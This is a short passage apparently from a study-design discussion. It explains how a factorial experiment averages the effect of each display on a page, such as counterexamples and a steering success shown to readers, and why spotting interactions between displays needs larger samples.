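In such a design, each display's effect is averaged over pages with different combinations of the other displays, which is close to how people see them in a browser. The average could hide some interactions. For example, counterexamples may help less on a page that also shows a vivid steering success, because readers may trust the steered text more. Detecting an interaction takes a much larger sample than detecting an average effect, so the researchers would do best to choose one or two likely pairs in advance.
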